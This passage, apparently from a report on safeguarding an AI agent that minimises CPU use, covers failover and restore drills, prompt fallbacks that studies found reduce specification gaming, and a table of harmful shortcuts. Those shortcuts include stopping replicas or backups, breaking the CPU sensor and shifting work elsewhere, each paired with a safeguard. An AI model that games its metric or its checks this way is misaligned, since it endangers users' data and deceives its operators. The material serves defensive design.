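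A failover drill moves one site's traffic to another. In the earlier example, an agent cut two data centres to a capacity of 32,500 requests a second each. Each received 22,500 at peak. A drill at night, with half the traffic, would pass because one site could handle the combined 22,500. A drill at peak time would reveal the problem because one site would have to handle 45,000. To avoid causing an outage, engineers can move traffic gradually and stop when responses slow down. Here, that would happen after they had moved about 44% of one site's traffic.

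Drills work best if the agent can't predict them. If they always fall on the first Monday of the month, an agent that learns from results might learn that backups affect its results only on that day.

### Telling an agent what the task is for

A language-model agent's instructions can also state the system guarantees. The available experiments mostly test prohibitions or permission to give up, and do not isolate the effect of explaining the task's purpose.

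Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a fallback for impossible tasks, such as skipping a summary when the source file was empty. In the summary setting, specification gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The fallback worked less well for coding. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. Instructions that forbade a specific exploit almost eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference in coding.

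For an agent that minimises CPU use, the equivalent fallback is an instruction to stop and report when it can find no more harmless savings. This instruction is easy to add and removes the pressure to invent a saving.

SAIR's prompt comes closer to explaining a purpose. It makes response time the primary goal and cost the secondary one, and warns against cutting resources by more than half. It also tells the model that slow responses combined with low utilisation mean the service needs more capacity. Su and colleagues did not run the agent without this text, so its effect is unknown.

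To test whether explaining the purpose of a guarantee helps more than a prohibition, researchers could give agents the same CPU task, with an unlabelled standby server, under three different prompts. The first would ask only for lower CPU use, the second would also forbid stopping database replicas, and the third would explain that customers' records must survive the loss of any two machines. If only the third prompt led agents to investigate the standby before stopping it, the explanation would have helped where the prohibition did not. An agent that understood the purpose could still fail to work out what the server was for.

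### The CPU agent with safeguards

Suppose a storage service uses 20 cores. Answering requests takes 8, three database replicas take 6, backups and logging take 2, and forgotten jobs take the remaining 4. The agent can harmlessly save about 4 cores by stopping the forgotten jobs, and more by making the code more efficient. A sudden saving of 7 cores would be a reason to investigate.

| What the agent might do | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
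|---|---|---|
| Stop two of the three replicas | A minimum of three, which the agent can't change | All three end up on machines that share a power supply |
| Acknowledge writes after one copy | A locked setting | Another program with access changes the setting |
| Stop the backups | Monthly restore drills | Users lose data written or changed since the last good backup |
| Reject requests to save CPU | A constraint on successful answers, measured from outside | Errors affect a small group of users and barely change the average |
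| Remove the spare capacity at both sites | Failover drills at peak time | A real failure coincides with unusually high demand |
| Break the CPU sensor | A separate power meter | The fault is smaller than the meter's error |
| Pass work to another team's machines | A target that covers both teams | The work moves to an outside supplier |

The safeguards also have to work together. A controller that slows processors to keep CPU use within a target could trigger the feedback loop described earlier with an admission controller, even if each stays within its own limits. Controlling processor speed and admission jointly would prevent this, but a minimum replica count would not.

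The hardest guarantee to protect is one that nobody has listed. Suppose one of the apparently forgotten jobs produces a monthly report that the finance team needs. No constraint covers it, no drill tests it, and customers' requests succeed without it. Quantilisation would help if engineers rarely stop jobs they don't recognise. Reversible steps would also help. If the agent suspends the job and keeps its data for 35 days, the finance team will notice the missing report in time to restore the job. That period would probably be too short for a job that runs once a year.
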